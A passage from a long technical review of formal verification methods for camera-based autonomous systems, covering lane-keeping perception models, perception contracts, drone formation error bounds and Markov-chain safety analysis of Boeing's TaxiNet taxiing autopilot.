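y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2.

Suppose first that the offset must never grow. Then |y − e| can be at most 2|y|. If the car is left of the centre, so that y is positive, the error e can be anywhere from −y to 3y, and the largest ball around the true value has radius |y|. A car 50 centimetres off centre therefore tolerates an error of up to 50 centimetres in either direction. A car exactly at the centre tolerates no error, because any correction moves it away.

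If the car only needs to stay within 1 metre of the centre, then |y − e| can be at most 2, and the radius is 2 − |y|.

| Distance from the centre | Tolerated error if the offset must never grow | Tolerated error if the car must stay within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 2 m |
| 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 1.75 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |

The two rules set the same requirement at the edge but completely different ones in the middle. The first rule requires the best perception in the middle, where the car is safest.

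All states in a cell share one radius, so the worst state determines it. Under the first rule, a cell from 0.3 to 0.6 metres gets a radius of 0.3. If we split that cell in half, the outer half gets 0.45. A cell that touches the centre line gets zero, however thin it is.

A systematic error can make things worse. Suppose the network's readings are on average 10 centimetres too far right. When the car is 5 centimetres left of the centre, the typical reading is 5 centimetres right, and the controller moves the car to 7.5 centimetres left. Even the average output breaks the first rule, so the model allows no output in that state, although the extra 2.5 centimetres are harmless on a lane 4 metres wide.

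### Reading the precision maps

Hsieh and colleagues measured precision separately in every cell. Their grids have eight strips, each 30 centimetres wide, and 5, 10 or 20 bands of heading. They drew states and conditions uniformly, using images from simulated roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the true precision in any one cell is at most 0.062 below the observed share of hits, with 90% confidence.

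In the finest grid, several cells had more than 90% of outputs inside the ball. If we observe 90% in a cell, we can establish a precision of only about 84% with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 87% with the exact binomial bound. To establish 90% with Hoeffding's inequality, we need at least 289 of the cell's 300 outputs to be inside the ball.

All the maps have a patch of very low precision in the middle, where the car is well centred and parallel to the lane, as we would expect from the one-dimensional car. Hsieh and colleagues have good evidence that the patch doesn't mean LaneNet is bad at reading a road straight ahead, because they kept the network and changed the rule. When they required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the patch disappeared. When they changed the error measure, the low-precision cells moved to where the new measure was zero. With error measured by distance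 alone, the cells formed a band along the centre line, whatever the heading. With a measure that is zero whenever heading and distance call for opposite corrections of equal size, the band ran diagonally across the map.

Two corners of the map, where the car is near the edge of the grid and pointing out of the lane, stayed white under the relaxed rule. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) studied the same car in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* and report that LaneNet often fails in this situation, after which the controller steers the car off the road. The relaxed rule is useful because it removes the harmless white cells and leaves these dangerous ones visible.

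Finer grids raised the precision, partly because a straight line fits the network's average better over a small range of states, and partly because fewer cells contain a very demanding state. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised precision, because the outputs varied less. But the number of cells multiplies with each extra dimension of the percept, so Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states into four quadrants and eight levels of tracking error, and found the same pattern.

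They warn against interpreting this probability as "a probability of system-level safety". The test distribution is uniform, whereas a real car spends most of its time near the centre of the lane and may drive for an hour in one kind of light. Nobody can convert the precision into a probability of leaving the lane without knowing how the test distribution relates to the states and conditions the car will meet.

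Hsieh and colleagues also ran the car with the model in place of LaneNet, using the coarsest grid and picking a random percept from the ball at each step. In 50 runs of 3 seconds, the average tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet, and both differed from the car with perfect perception in similar ways. This suggests that regression captured the network's systematic errors. The runs started between 0.6 and 0.9 metres from the centre, with headings within 3 degrees of the lane, so they provide no evidence about the white corners. LaneNet's individual outputs could also fall outside the ball even though the average tracking errors were similar.

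The second test case was CropFollow, a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. It uses a different network, ResNet-18, and turns by skidding its wheels. It must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle of the row and within 30 degrees of the row's direction, because beyond that angle the camera faces the plants and the network's output becomes very inaccurate. The images came from five simulated fields, with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The maps again had white corners where the robot was far from the middle of the row and pointing outwards, and a white diagonal band where the error measure is zero. Finer grids also helped. The explanation of the maps therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to LaneNet or the car, although both cases come from the same group and simulator.

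### Perception contracts

A ball only crudely approximates the set of harmless percepts. In the one-dimensional example, a car 0.5 metres left of the centre can tolerate errors from −0.5 to 1.5 metres, but the ball around the truth covers only errors from −0.5 to 0.5 metres. An error of 1 metre would count as a miss, even though it would move the car to 0.25 metres right of the centre, closer than it was before.

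Astorga and colleagues replaced the ball with a perception contract that can take other shapes. The contract is a decision tree whose branches are simple inequalities on pairs of a true value and an estimate. One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and heading roughly 6 to 9 degrees towards it. If the errors in distance and heading, in metres and radians, add up to less than 0.163, the contract only requires heading errors that steer the car outwards to be below 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees. It sets no limit on heading errors that steer the car inwards, whereas a ball has to limit errors in both directions.

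Two programs take turns constructing the tree. The learner starts with examples of harmless outputs from the real network and builds a tree that accepts all of them. The teacher, again Gurobi, searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair as a harmful example, and the learner builds a new tree. This repeats until the teacher finds no such pair, so the final tree accepts all the harmless outputs in the training data and no harmful ones that Gurobi can find. Gurobi's rounding errors sometimes produce false counterexamples. When all the counterexamples turned out to be false, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it in those cases.

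They also relaxed the invariant near the lane centre to let the tracking error grow as long as it stays below 1. This raised the number of cells with only harmless outputs among the 24,144 training examples from 22 to 30, out of 40. With the relaxed invariant and a speed anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 metres per second, they found contracts for all 40 cells.

Astorga and colleagues compared contracts with balls on the same car at a fixed speed. The contracts in this table use only the errors in distance and heading, and the shares are averages over cells.

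| | Balls | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a model, out of 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Time per cell | 5 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Harmless training outputs accepted, in cells where all were harmless | 94.7% | 100% |
| Harmless training outputs accepted, in other cells | 50.9% | 100% |

In the second kind of cell, balls rejected about half of the harmless outputs. An output that a well-fitted contract rejects is much more likely to break the invariant than one that a ball rejects, so the extra minute and a half of computation is worthwhile.

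The contracts were also accurate on new images from 800 simulated 20-second drives. With the relaxed rule, they classified 99.9% of outputs correctly in cells where all the training outputs had been harmless, and between 80% and 89% in the others. A classification is correct if the contract accepts a harmless output or rejects a harmful one, so the score can be high even in a cell where the network often fails.

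One of the rejected images shows a three-lane road with the car in the right-hand lane, pointing towards the middle one. LaneNet found only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller held the car's course when it should have steered right. At low speed this didn't break the invariant, but at higher speed it would have. Checking only whether the slow car stayed within the invariant would have missed the error. The contract rejects the estimate because an estimate has to be harmless at every speed the model covers.

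Later work applied contracts to aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers vision-based landing, and *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025) extends contracts from safety to stability, meaning that the system settles towards its target. The 2025 paper also uses them to determine the range of conditions in which a visual controller is reliable.

In all of this work, the evidence that the real network satisfies the contract comes only from samples. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids this by modelling how the image changes with the state. It describes the uncertainty in an image as geometric changes and computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the modelled system can reach. This gives a proof, whereas the contracts have a miss rate, but the proof covers only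 the visual effects that the geometric model includes.

### Working back from the estimate to the truth

A contract takes the true value as an input, so testers can check it in a simulator, but a vehicle can't check it on the road. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) introduces an inverse contract, which takes the estimate and returns a region that should contain the true value. A small neural network computes this region, an ellipsoid, and its training penalises both regions that miss the true value and regions that are larger than necessary.

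In a hardware test, a quadcopter had to land on a pad, using a camera to locate a printed marker. The main source of error was a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. If the ellipsoid was too big to fit inside the target area, the quadcopter flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten attempts, while the same procedure without the learned region failed nine times. The difference is large, but ten successes in a row only rule out failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

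The inverse contract depended heavily on its training conditions. Sun and colleagues report that, with the same camera settings as in training, the true value fell outside the ellipsoid 0.19% of the time. They describe the test as about 300 measurements, in which a single miss would be 0.33%, so the figure is best read as "almost never". The rate rose to 11.05% when they lengthened the camera's buffer from one image to five, which increased the lag but left the marker, the room and the drone unchanged.

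Miao and colleagues used the same idea in their cruise-control correction. At each step, their system picks the riskiest of the states that could have produced the estimate, then steers and brakes as if the car were in that state. If the car can stay safe from the riskiest state, it should also stay safe from its true one. They tested 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the real networks.

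Miao and colleagues blame poor conformance for the failures that remained after correction, but their results vary greatly between controllers. In the 15 bad-weather scenarios for each controller, the correction prevented failure in all 15 with a simple geometric steering rule, 12 with a modified Stanley controller, and 6 with Pure Pursuit. All three groups used the same tracks, weather and perception networks. Poor conformance may be necessary for a failure, but it can't explain these differences by itself. On test data, the learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so a typical drive presumably included many misses, and some controllers tolerated them much better than others.

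The scenarios that the correction saved from failure took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. A system that always assumed the worst could easily have driven very slowly or stopped.

### Perception models built from failures

Shromona Ghosh (not the Ghosh who wrote *Koord*), Pant and colleagues at Berkeley instead built perception models to design a controller that copes with the network's errors. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), they first design a controller assuming that perception is perfect or nearly perfect, then use the *VERIFAI* toolkit to search the simulator for runs in which the car fails. From the failed runs they learn a model of the perception errors, redesign the controller to withstand them, and search again. They stop when the search finds no more failures within a fixed number of attempts.

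The perception model groups the data from failed runs into clusters. Within each cluster, it allows any estimate between a lower and an upper line that enclose all the recorded estimates. Outside the clusters, it assumes no error. The data therefore determines the range of estimates the model allows, and the controller has to be adjusted to that range. Hsieh and colleagues instead keep the controller fixed and fit the model to what the controller tolerates.

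In the Berkeley lane-keeping example, the car measured its heading accurately with a compass and a map, but estimated its distance from the lane centre with a camera. The first controller gave distance a weight of 0.8 and heading a weight of 0.5. The final weights, learned from 11 failed runs, were 0.63 for distance and 3.93 for heading, so the car steered mainly by the more reliable measurement. A poster by Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia shows the process succeeding in the fifth round.

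The second example was a car braking for traffic cones next to a broken-down vehicle, with another car close behind. The network sometimes estimated that distant cones were much nearer than they were, so the first controller braked hard too early and the car behind ran into it. Some failures occurred only when the broken-down vehicle was similar in colour to the cones. The final controller, based on 40 failed runs, used the estimated distance only when it was below 16.5 metres, down from 25 in the first controller. At longer range it slowed to a moderate speed.

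This approach can repair a system, which a precision map can't do by itself, but its guarantee is weaker. Because the model assumes zero error outside the clusters, it may exclude errors that the real network makes, so a proof with this model doesn't carry over to the real car. The guarantee therefore depends on the final search, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge can miss counterexamples. The approach also has no equivalent of precision, because failures found by a targeted search are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate a rate.

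Random samples, by contrast, can miss rare failures. Ghosh and colleagues note that the lane-keeping failures were corner cases that did not turn up in uniformly random data, which is the kind of data used to build the precision maps. With 300 images in a cell, a failure that affects one image in a thousand has about a 74% chance of not appearing. A directed search of the high-precision cells would be a sensible addition to the maps, since engineers are most likely to stop looking there.

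## Drones that hold formation using camera images

In the last case of the thesis, Hsieh studies drones without GPS that have to form a triangle or a square using camera images. Unlike a lane-keeping car's mistake about its position, a drone's mistake can affect the others, because a drone that moves the wrong way changes what its neighbours have to correct.

The perception model is again an approximate abstraction, but here the sampled errors, rather than the safety rule, determine its size. A calculation then shows how far the formation can drift.

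### Relative position from two images

Each drone points a camera at the ground and receives the image that a neighbour took at the same moment. Software finds distinctive points in both images, such as corners and edges, and matches those that show the same spot on the ground. With at least eight matches, it can solve for the rotation between the cameras and the direction from one to the other. It can't calculate the distance between them from the images alone, because a small scene close by can look the same as a large one far away. It therefore works out the scale from the drone's altitude.

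The design follows *Vision-Based Distributed Formation Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Fathian, Doucette and colleagues, 2018), which simulated groups of three and nine drones. That paper also includes a collision-avoidance rule: a drone whose planned direction leads to a collision turns by up to 90 degrees, and stops if that isn't enough. Hsieh's controller has no such rule, so its drones stay apart only if their estimates are good enough.

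### An error bound with steps

Hsieh measured the errors in the AirSim simulator by keeping one drone in place, putting a second at 10,000 random positions within 20 metres of it, and comparing each estimated position with the true one. The largest errors grew with distance, and sharply beyond about 14 metres. Drones that far apart photograph mostly different ground, and the software often finds fewer than eight matches.

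The model bounds the error with a step function of distance. Hsieh divides the distances into ranges and uses the largest sampled error in each range as its bound, while ensuring that the bound never decreases as the distance grows. Beyond the last range, the model allows any error. A single bound for all distances would be much more pessimistic because it would have to cover the useless estimates from 15 or 20 metres.

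Fog increases the errors. At a fog setting of 0.05, the software found only one match in a pair of images from a mountain landscape. The median error relative to distance hardly changed until the fog reached that level, but the 75th percentile rose much more. A test that reported only the median would have missed most of the deterioration.

### How perception errors move the formation

Each drone compares the estimated relative position of every neighbour with the desired one and adds up the differences to get its commanded velocity. If it sees a neighbour 6 metres ahead that should be 5 metres ahead, that neighbour adds 1 metre per second forwards to the commanded velocity. Hsieh's model assumes that the drone reaches this velocity instantly.

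Suppose that all N drones can see each other and that no estimate is off by more than g. For drones i and j, let the formation error e be their true relative position minus the desired one. Its rate of change is j's velocity minus i's.

Without perception errors, this rate is −Ne. The two drones' reactions to each other contribute −2e. Each of the other N − 2 drones contributes −e, because i and j both steer by it, and their formation errors relative to it differ by exactly e. Perception errors add a disturbance. Each drone makes N − 1 estimates, so the disturbance to the pair is at most 2(N − 1)g. The formation error shrinks whenever N|e| is larger than this, so it settles within

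2(N − 1)g / N.

For four drones, this bound is 1.5g. No smaller bound holds in general, because the error reaches 1.5g if all of i's mistakes push i one way and all of j's push j the other way.

Hsieh's theorem gives a looser bound, g√(N(N − 1)/2), or about 2.45g for four drones. It comes from using an energy argument to bound the sum of the squared formation errors, then working out how large one error can be within that sum. However, a formula a page later also divides by the connectivity of the communication graph inside the square root. The connectivity is N when all the drones see each other, so this formula gives 1.22g for four drones, which is less than the 1.5g they can actually reach.

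The energy argument would give the smaller formula if its steps were right, but two of them are wrong. Hsieh bounds half the sum of the squared errors and then uses the result as a bound on the whole sum. Hsieh also assumes that a pair's error is largest when one drone is out of place and all the others are in formation, but it is largest when two drones are displaced in opposite directions. The theorem's bound is still valid because it leaves out the division by the connectivity, and this omission more than makes up for both mistakes.

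The published version, *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2024), doesn't help to choose between the formulas because it drops the formation bound and proves safety for a different controller. Koh's undergraduate thesis (2023), which has the same title, still lists combining the perception bound with the convergence proof as future work.

The difference between the two valid bounds matters more in larger groups. The last two columns show the largest g for which the proof still rules out collisions between drones that should be 5 metres apart.

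| Drones | Direct bound | Hsieh's bound | Limit on g, direct | Limit on g, Hsieh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33g | 1.73g | 3.75 m | 2.89 m |
| 4 | 1.50g | 2.45g | 3.33 m | 2.04 m |
| 10 | 1.80g | 6.71g | 2.78 m | 0.75 m |

The direct bound never exceeds 2g, however many drones there are. But g itself is larger in a larger formation, because the outer drones are farther apart.

### Staying close keeps the errors small

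The value of g depends on how far apart the drones are, which is the quantity the proof is meant to limit. Using the largest error at any distance would avoid this circularity, but it would include the region where vision fails. Hsieh instead argues locally that while the drones stay close to the formation, the perception errors stay small, which in turn keeps the drones close.

This works only if they are close to begin with. Let D be the longest distance in the desired formation, and suppose that no perception error exceeds g as long as the drones are at most d apart. If every pair starts with a formation error of at most d − D, then no pair is more than d apart and g applies to every estimate. The formation errors can't grow past d − D as long as

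D + 2(N − 1)g / N ≤ d.

The longest distance, D, has to be used for every pair because a drone's velocity depends on all its estimates, including the worst one. In a square with 5-metre sides, D is the diagonal, 7.07 metres.

Hsieh's search for a suitable g and d uses the formula with the connectivity, so it can accept a pair of values that doesn't work. Suppose errors stay below 1.4 metres up to a distance of 9 metres. The formula gives 7.07 + 1.22 × 1.4, or about 8.8 metres, which is less than 9, so the search accepts the pair. The correct sum is 7.07 + 2.1, or about 9.2 metres, so two drones could drift more than 9 metres apart, where the error may be larger.

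Even with correct values, Hsieh's guarantee of separation applies only once the drones have settled, and they could collide before then. The equation for e can also help rule out these collisions. With perfect perception, the relative position of two drones moves in a straight line from its starting value to the desired one. Perception errors push it off this line by at most 2(N − 1)g/N. If the line stays farther than that from zero and g holds for the whole approach, the two drones can't meet.

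### Flights in fog

Hsieh tested the bound in a simulated neighbourhood in AirSim. Three drones started in a line with 6-metre gaps and had to form a triangle. Four drones started with 4-metre gaps and had to form a square. Both shapes had 5-metre sides. Each setting had ten runs, with fog at 0, 0.01 and 0.02.

In both cases, the drones at the ends of the line start 12 metres apart. They should be 5 metres apart in the triangle and at most 7.07 metres apart in the square, so their formation error starts at 7 metres for the triangle and at least 4.9 metres for the square. The local argument can cover these flights from the start only if its error bound holds for distances up to at least 12 metres, which is a little below the distance at which the estimates break down.

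Hsieh reports that the distances always stayed within their bounds. The formation became less steady in fog, but the bounds also widened, because Hsieh sampled the perception errors again for each fog level. The experiment therefore supports the method of deriving a bound for known weather, but doesn't show that a bound measured in clear air holds in fog. A drone relying on these bounds would need an estimate of how thick the fog is.

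Once the bound on the formation error exceeds the desired distance, the proof no longer guarantees that the drones won't collide. Hsieh acknowledges this but doesn't say how much fog it takes. For the square, it happens when the perception error reaches about 2 metres with Hsieh's bound, or 3.3 metres with the direct bound. The drones may therefore be provably safe in some of the fog that Hsieh's bound rules out.

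In several of the four-drone runs without fog, a distance came very close to its limit. If the limit was 2.45g, this is odd, because settled drones should never be more than 1.5g out of place. The drones may not have settled yet, some estimates may have been off by more than g, or the simulated drones, which have momentum, may not have followed the equation closely. Hsieh may also have drawn the limit using the formula that gives the smaller value. Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety, as are the quadcopter's ten safe landings.

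### The largest error so far

Hsieh's g is the largest error in the sample, and the paper does not give the probability that a later error will be larger. If the 10,000 sampled positions are spread evenly over the circle, about half are more than 14 metres away, and only about 225 are between 4 and 5 metres away. A new error from that range would exceed the largest of those 225 with a probability of up to 1 in 226, and four drones make 12 estimates in every round.

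One bad estimate has a limited effect, because a drone acts on it only until the next image. An estimate that is 10 metres off for a tenth of a second moves the drone by 1 metre, and if its neighbour makes the matching mistake from the same two images, the distance between them changes by 2 metres. The drones then start to correct the formation. Several bad estimates in a row are more dangerous, and fog or featureless ground could easily cause them.

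*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to attach a probability to a step-shaped bound. Waite and colleagues record whole runs, divide the states into regions, and note the largest error of each run in each region. For example, with five distance ranges and 99 recorded flights, the largest error recorded in each range would bound every error in that range during a new flight, with a probability of at least 95% for all five ranges together. The new flight must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones and use the same controller. They tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill, not on drones.

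*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow a leader by camera. Errors in the follower's estimate of the leader's position are largest when the leader is near the edge of the image, so the method uses a wider error bound there. The leader's true position isn't available to the follower, so it must choose the bound using its own estimate. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, including the surroundings, so it would not carry over from clear weather to fog.

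Published error figures often can't supply a value for g because they are averages, and a proof like Hsieh's would need the largest errors. *Vision-Based Leader-Follower Formation Control for Cooperative UAVs in GPS-Degraded Environments* (Angadi, Budda and colleagues, 2026) reports a root-mean-square position error of 0.25 metres for a simulated drone following another in a straight line, and 0.58 metres in poor visibility. The largest deviations were more than twice as large, at 0.60 and 1.20 metres. The paper doesn't offer a safety proof.

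### A minimum distance

Hsieh's thesis counts the drones as safe if no two are at exactly the same point. As in SkyTrakx, the proof must allow for the size of the aircraft, here by subtracting the width of a drone from the desired distance. If the drones in the square must stay at least 1 metre apart, the direct bound requires g to be below 2.67 metres instead of 3.33.

The published paper sets a minimum and a maximum distance, but only between consecutive drones in a chain. Two drones that are both 5 metres from the one between them in the chain could still collide with each other.

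The controller rounds every distance to a power of some number, such as 1.2, and every angle to one of a fixed set of directions. If an estimate rounds to the same value as the truth, the perception error has no effect. With powers of 1.2, the estimate of a 5-metre distance could be off by a little under half a metre without effect. The permitted error grows in proportion to the distance, which suits how the vision system behaves. However, the proof assumes that the drones always move exactly to a rounded position. A drone that stops short of its position is closer to the next rounding boundary and tolerates less error.

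The proof also restricts where the drones can start. Every move preserves the product of the rounded distances along the chain, so the desired formation must have the same product as the starting one. In the paper's example, distances of 0.8 and 2.5 metres can become 1.44 and 1.44, but not 2 and 2.

Hsieh and colleagues chose the rounding to cover 99% or 90% of the sampled estimates, because covering all of them could make it too coarse for the safety proof. Even at 99%, one sampled estimate in a hundred is left out, and the proof doesn't cover what happens after such a miss. The rounding has to be coarser in fog, and in thick enough fog no starting position satisfies the conditions for safety.

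## An aircraft that taxis using a neural network

The perception models for the car and the drones list the possible outputs but not how likely each one is. A model can instead give each output a probability, and the analysis then yields the probability that the whole system fails. Researchers have tried both kinds of model on an experimental Boeing autopilot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway.

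The autopilot depends on TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers. It takes a colour picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images, on which the network's average error was 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

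### From counted errors to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They divided the position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three: left, straight and right, with the boundaries at about 12 degrees. Then they counted how often the network reported each band for images from each true band. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

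| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network outputs "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021.

These probabilities let us model the closed loop as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between a finite number of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all the reports that make the controller issue a command leading to the second.

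A version with only three headings can be worked by hand. Suppose the controller turns right when the report is "left", turns left when it is "right", and otherwise holds its heading. Each turn changes the heading by one band, and an aircraft that already points right and turns right again breaks the 35-degree limit. The matrix then gives these chances for one step:

| From | To straight | To left | To right | Limit broken |
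|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.107 |

An aircraft that starts out straight points right after one step with probability 0.304. It can break the limit in the second step only if it is pointing right, so the chance of failure within two steps is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. The chance that it points right after the second step is 0.675 × 0.304 + 0.304 × 0.377 = 0.320. The third step adds 0.320 × 0.107, bringing the total chance of failure to 6.7%. The total is 10% after four steps and about 50% after 20.

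Every failure in this example begins with the network reporting "left" for an aircraft that points straight and ends with it reporting "left" for one that points right. The network's overall heading accuracy, 70%, does not reveal this pattern. The matrix contains 211 heading errors like the second, in which the network confuses left and right. *Closed-loop Analysis* says that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking the left of the centre line for the right, but this is true only of position.

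The full model has 15 combinations of position and heading, and its controller uses both. Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed it with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in Markov chains. Analysing a run of 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. They consider short runs sufficient because a separate planning layer sets waypoints and the autopilot only steers from one to the next.

The entries of the matrix are themselves estimates, so the group also used a tool called FACT, which takes the counts and returns a confidence interval for the final probability. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the chance of breaking each limit within four steps came out at no more than a few per cent. FACT could not handle longer runs within two hours. (Later work on emergency braking carries an interval for each entry through the whole calculation instead.)

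The intervals leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. The network never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images taken when the aircraft pointed left, but by the 3/n rule it could still make this mistake on up to 0.14% of such images. This omission hardly matters in the three-heading example, because the aircraft rarely points left.

### Checking the network before trusting it

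*Closed-loop Analysis* also tests a run-time guard, a check that decides during operation whether to use the network's output. The group searched the activity of TaxiNet's neurons for patterns that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards the image and takes another. After discarding a fixed number of images in a row, it hands control to the pilot.

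Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. The group built new confusion matrices from only the images that passed, and the model with the guard had lower failure probabilities and narrower confidence intervals. The chance of handing over to the pilot was very small.

This last result depends heavily on the model's assumption that pictures fail the check independently of one another. Each picture has a 17.9% chance of failing, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%. But if a picture fails because of glare or a skid mark, the next one, taken a moment later, will probably fail too. If the cause always persisted, the chance of three failures in a row would be close to 17.9%. The guard would still prevent errors, but the pilot would have to take over much more often.

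### The weakest condition on perception

In their paper on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues start without the network. They first confirm that the controller and the aircraft's motion are safe with perfect perception. Then they allow perception to report anything at any time, and compute which reports would have to be ruled out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Combine the controller and the motion into one finite system, with an error state for a broken limit.
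2. Work backwards from the error state, and mark as failed every situation that leads there whatever perception reports next.
3. Merge situations that an observer could not tell apart. If one of them has failed, count the whole group as failed.
4. Keep every sequence of reports that never reaches a failed situation.

If the observer sees both the true states and the reports, the result is the weakest condition that guarantees safety: a perception component keeps the system safe if and only if it satisfies the condition. Any violation therefore shows a way the system can fail in the model. In the lane-keeping work, by contrast, an output could fall outside the ball of permitted percepts and still be harmless.

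The paper's main example uses a coarser grid than the closed-loop study, with three position bands (left, centre and right). One of the resulting conditions covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centre line and points between 12 and 35 degrees to the right. The network must then output "right, pointing right", "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right". Two of these outputs are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, the only command that keeps the aircraft within its limits.

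The paper also lists error rates for the network on this grid. Combining these rates with the conditions shows how often TaxiNet's report is exactly right, and how often the report is safe, in each state the aircraft can reach. Like the published model, this calculation assumes that position and heading errors are independent.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Exactly right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
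| Centre, straight | any | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, pointing left | hold heading, turn right | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, pointing right | hold heading, turn left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | hold heading, turn right | 22% | 99% |
| Left, pointing left | turn right | 31% | 97% |
| Right, straight | hold heading, turn left | 41% | 88% |
| Right, pointing right | turn left | 31% | 74% |

The dangerous state is the last one, where a quarter of the network's reports send the aircraft over a limit. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would instead start by improving the network on the left of the taxiway, where it is right 22% of the time when the aircraft points straight ahead, even though almost all of its mistakes there are harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to test the network and as a more lenient target in training. Boeing was using them to help write requirements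 for the network.

The same numbers give a 22% chance that an aircraft starting on the centre line breaks one of its limits within four steps. In the five-band model, the four-step intervals were at most a few per cent for each limit. Both models use the same network and let the aircraft move sideways by at most one band per step, but the coarser grid has bands more than 5 metres wide, so two bad commands are enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. The absolute probabilities therefore depend on the choice of grid as well as on the network. According to *Closed-loop Analysis*, Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact figures.

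### A monitor that works without the true state

Like a perception contract, these conditions refer to the true state, which is unknown during taxiing. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second condition that refers only to the network's reports. An onboard program can check the reports against this condition and stop the aircraft as soon as they violate it.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the network reports "left, straight". The controller turns right. From then on, the monitor accepts only a report that makes the controller turn left. If the next report is "centre, straight", the monitor stops the aircraft, even though it would have accepted this report one step earlier.

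The monitor can do this because, in the model, each report determines the command and each command determines the next state. The starting point and the list of reports are therefore enough to work out where the aircraft is, by a form of dead reckoning. The sizes of the published monitors fit this explanation exactly. With 3, 5 and 101 position bands, they have 7, 13 and 301 states, which is the number of combinations of position and heading minus the two that the aircraft can never enter. Păsăreanu and colleagues observed that the size grew in proportion to the number of possible reports, and took this as a sign that monitors would stay small in practice.

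The guarantee therefore depends on the motion model being exact. If a crosswind pushes a real aircraft half a band to the right, the monitor's calculated position is wrong from then on. If the motion were exactly predictable, the controller could steer by dead reckoning too, and would not need a camera. Engineers could add drift to the model, but the monitor would have to allow for every position the aircraft might have reached. As these positions spread out, there might be no report safe for all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that a condition on reports alone can be empty.

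They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never breaks its limits and to measure how often the monitor would intervene. The probability of an intervention approached 1 as the runs got longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. This is because the monitor stops the aircraft in exactly those runs that would otherwise break a limit, and only at the last step, so on the coarse grid it intervenes in 22% of runs within four steps. The model treats stopping as immediate, but a real aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards needs room to brake.

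### One model for each kind of light

Both analyses use a single set of error rates for all 11,108 images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the images into bright and dark groups. TaxiNet's heading was right for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The paper builds a separate confusion matrix for each group and defines a scenario as a fixed number of steps under one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light.

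The summary of each scenario consists of a matrix A, which gives the chance of going from each starting state to each final state without an error, and a list b, which gives the chance of an error from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row have the matrix A₁A₂ and the error chances b₁ + A₁b₂, because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet and its two kinds of light took 80 seconds, and combining them takes hardly any time.

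The table shows the chance of breaking a limit during two scenarios, or 40 steps. Each column gives the worst case over all starting distributions that put at least 90% probability on the stated position. In the last row, the model draws bright or dark light independently at each step, in the same proportions as in the original images. Using a single confusion matrix implies the same assumption about light.

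| Light | Centred and straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
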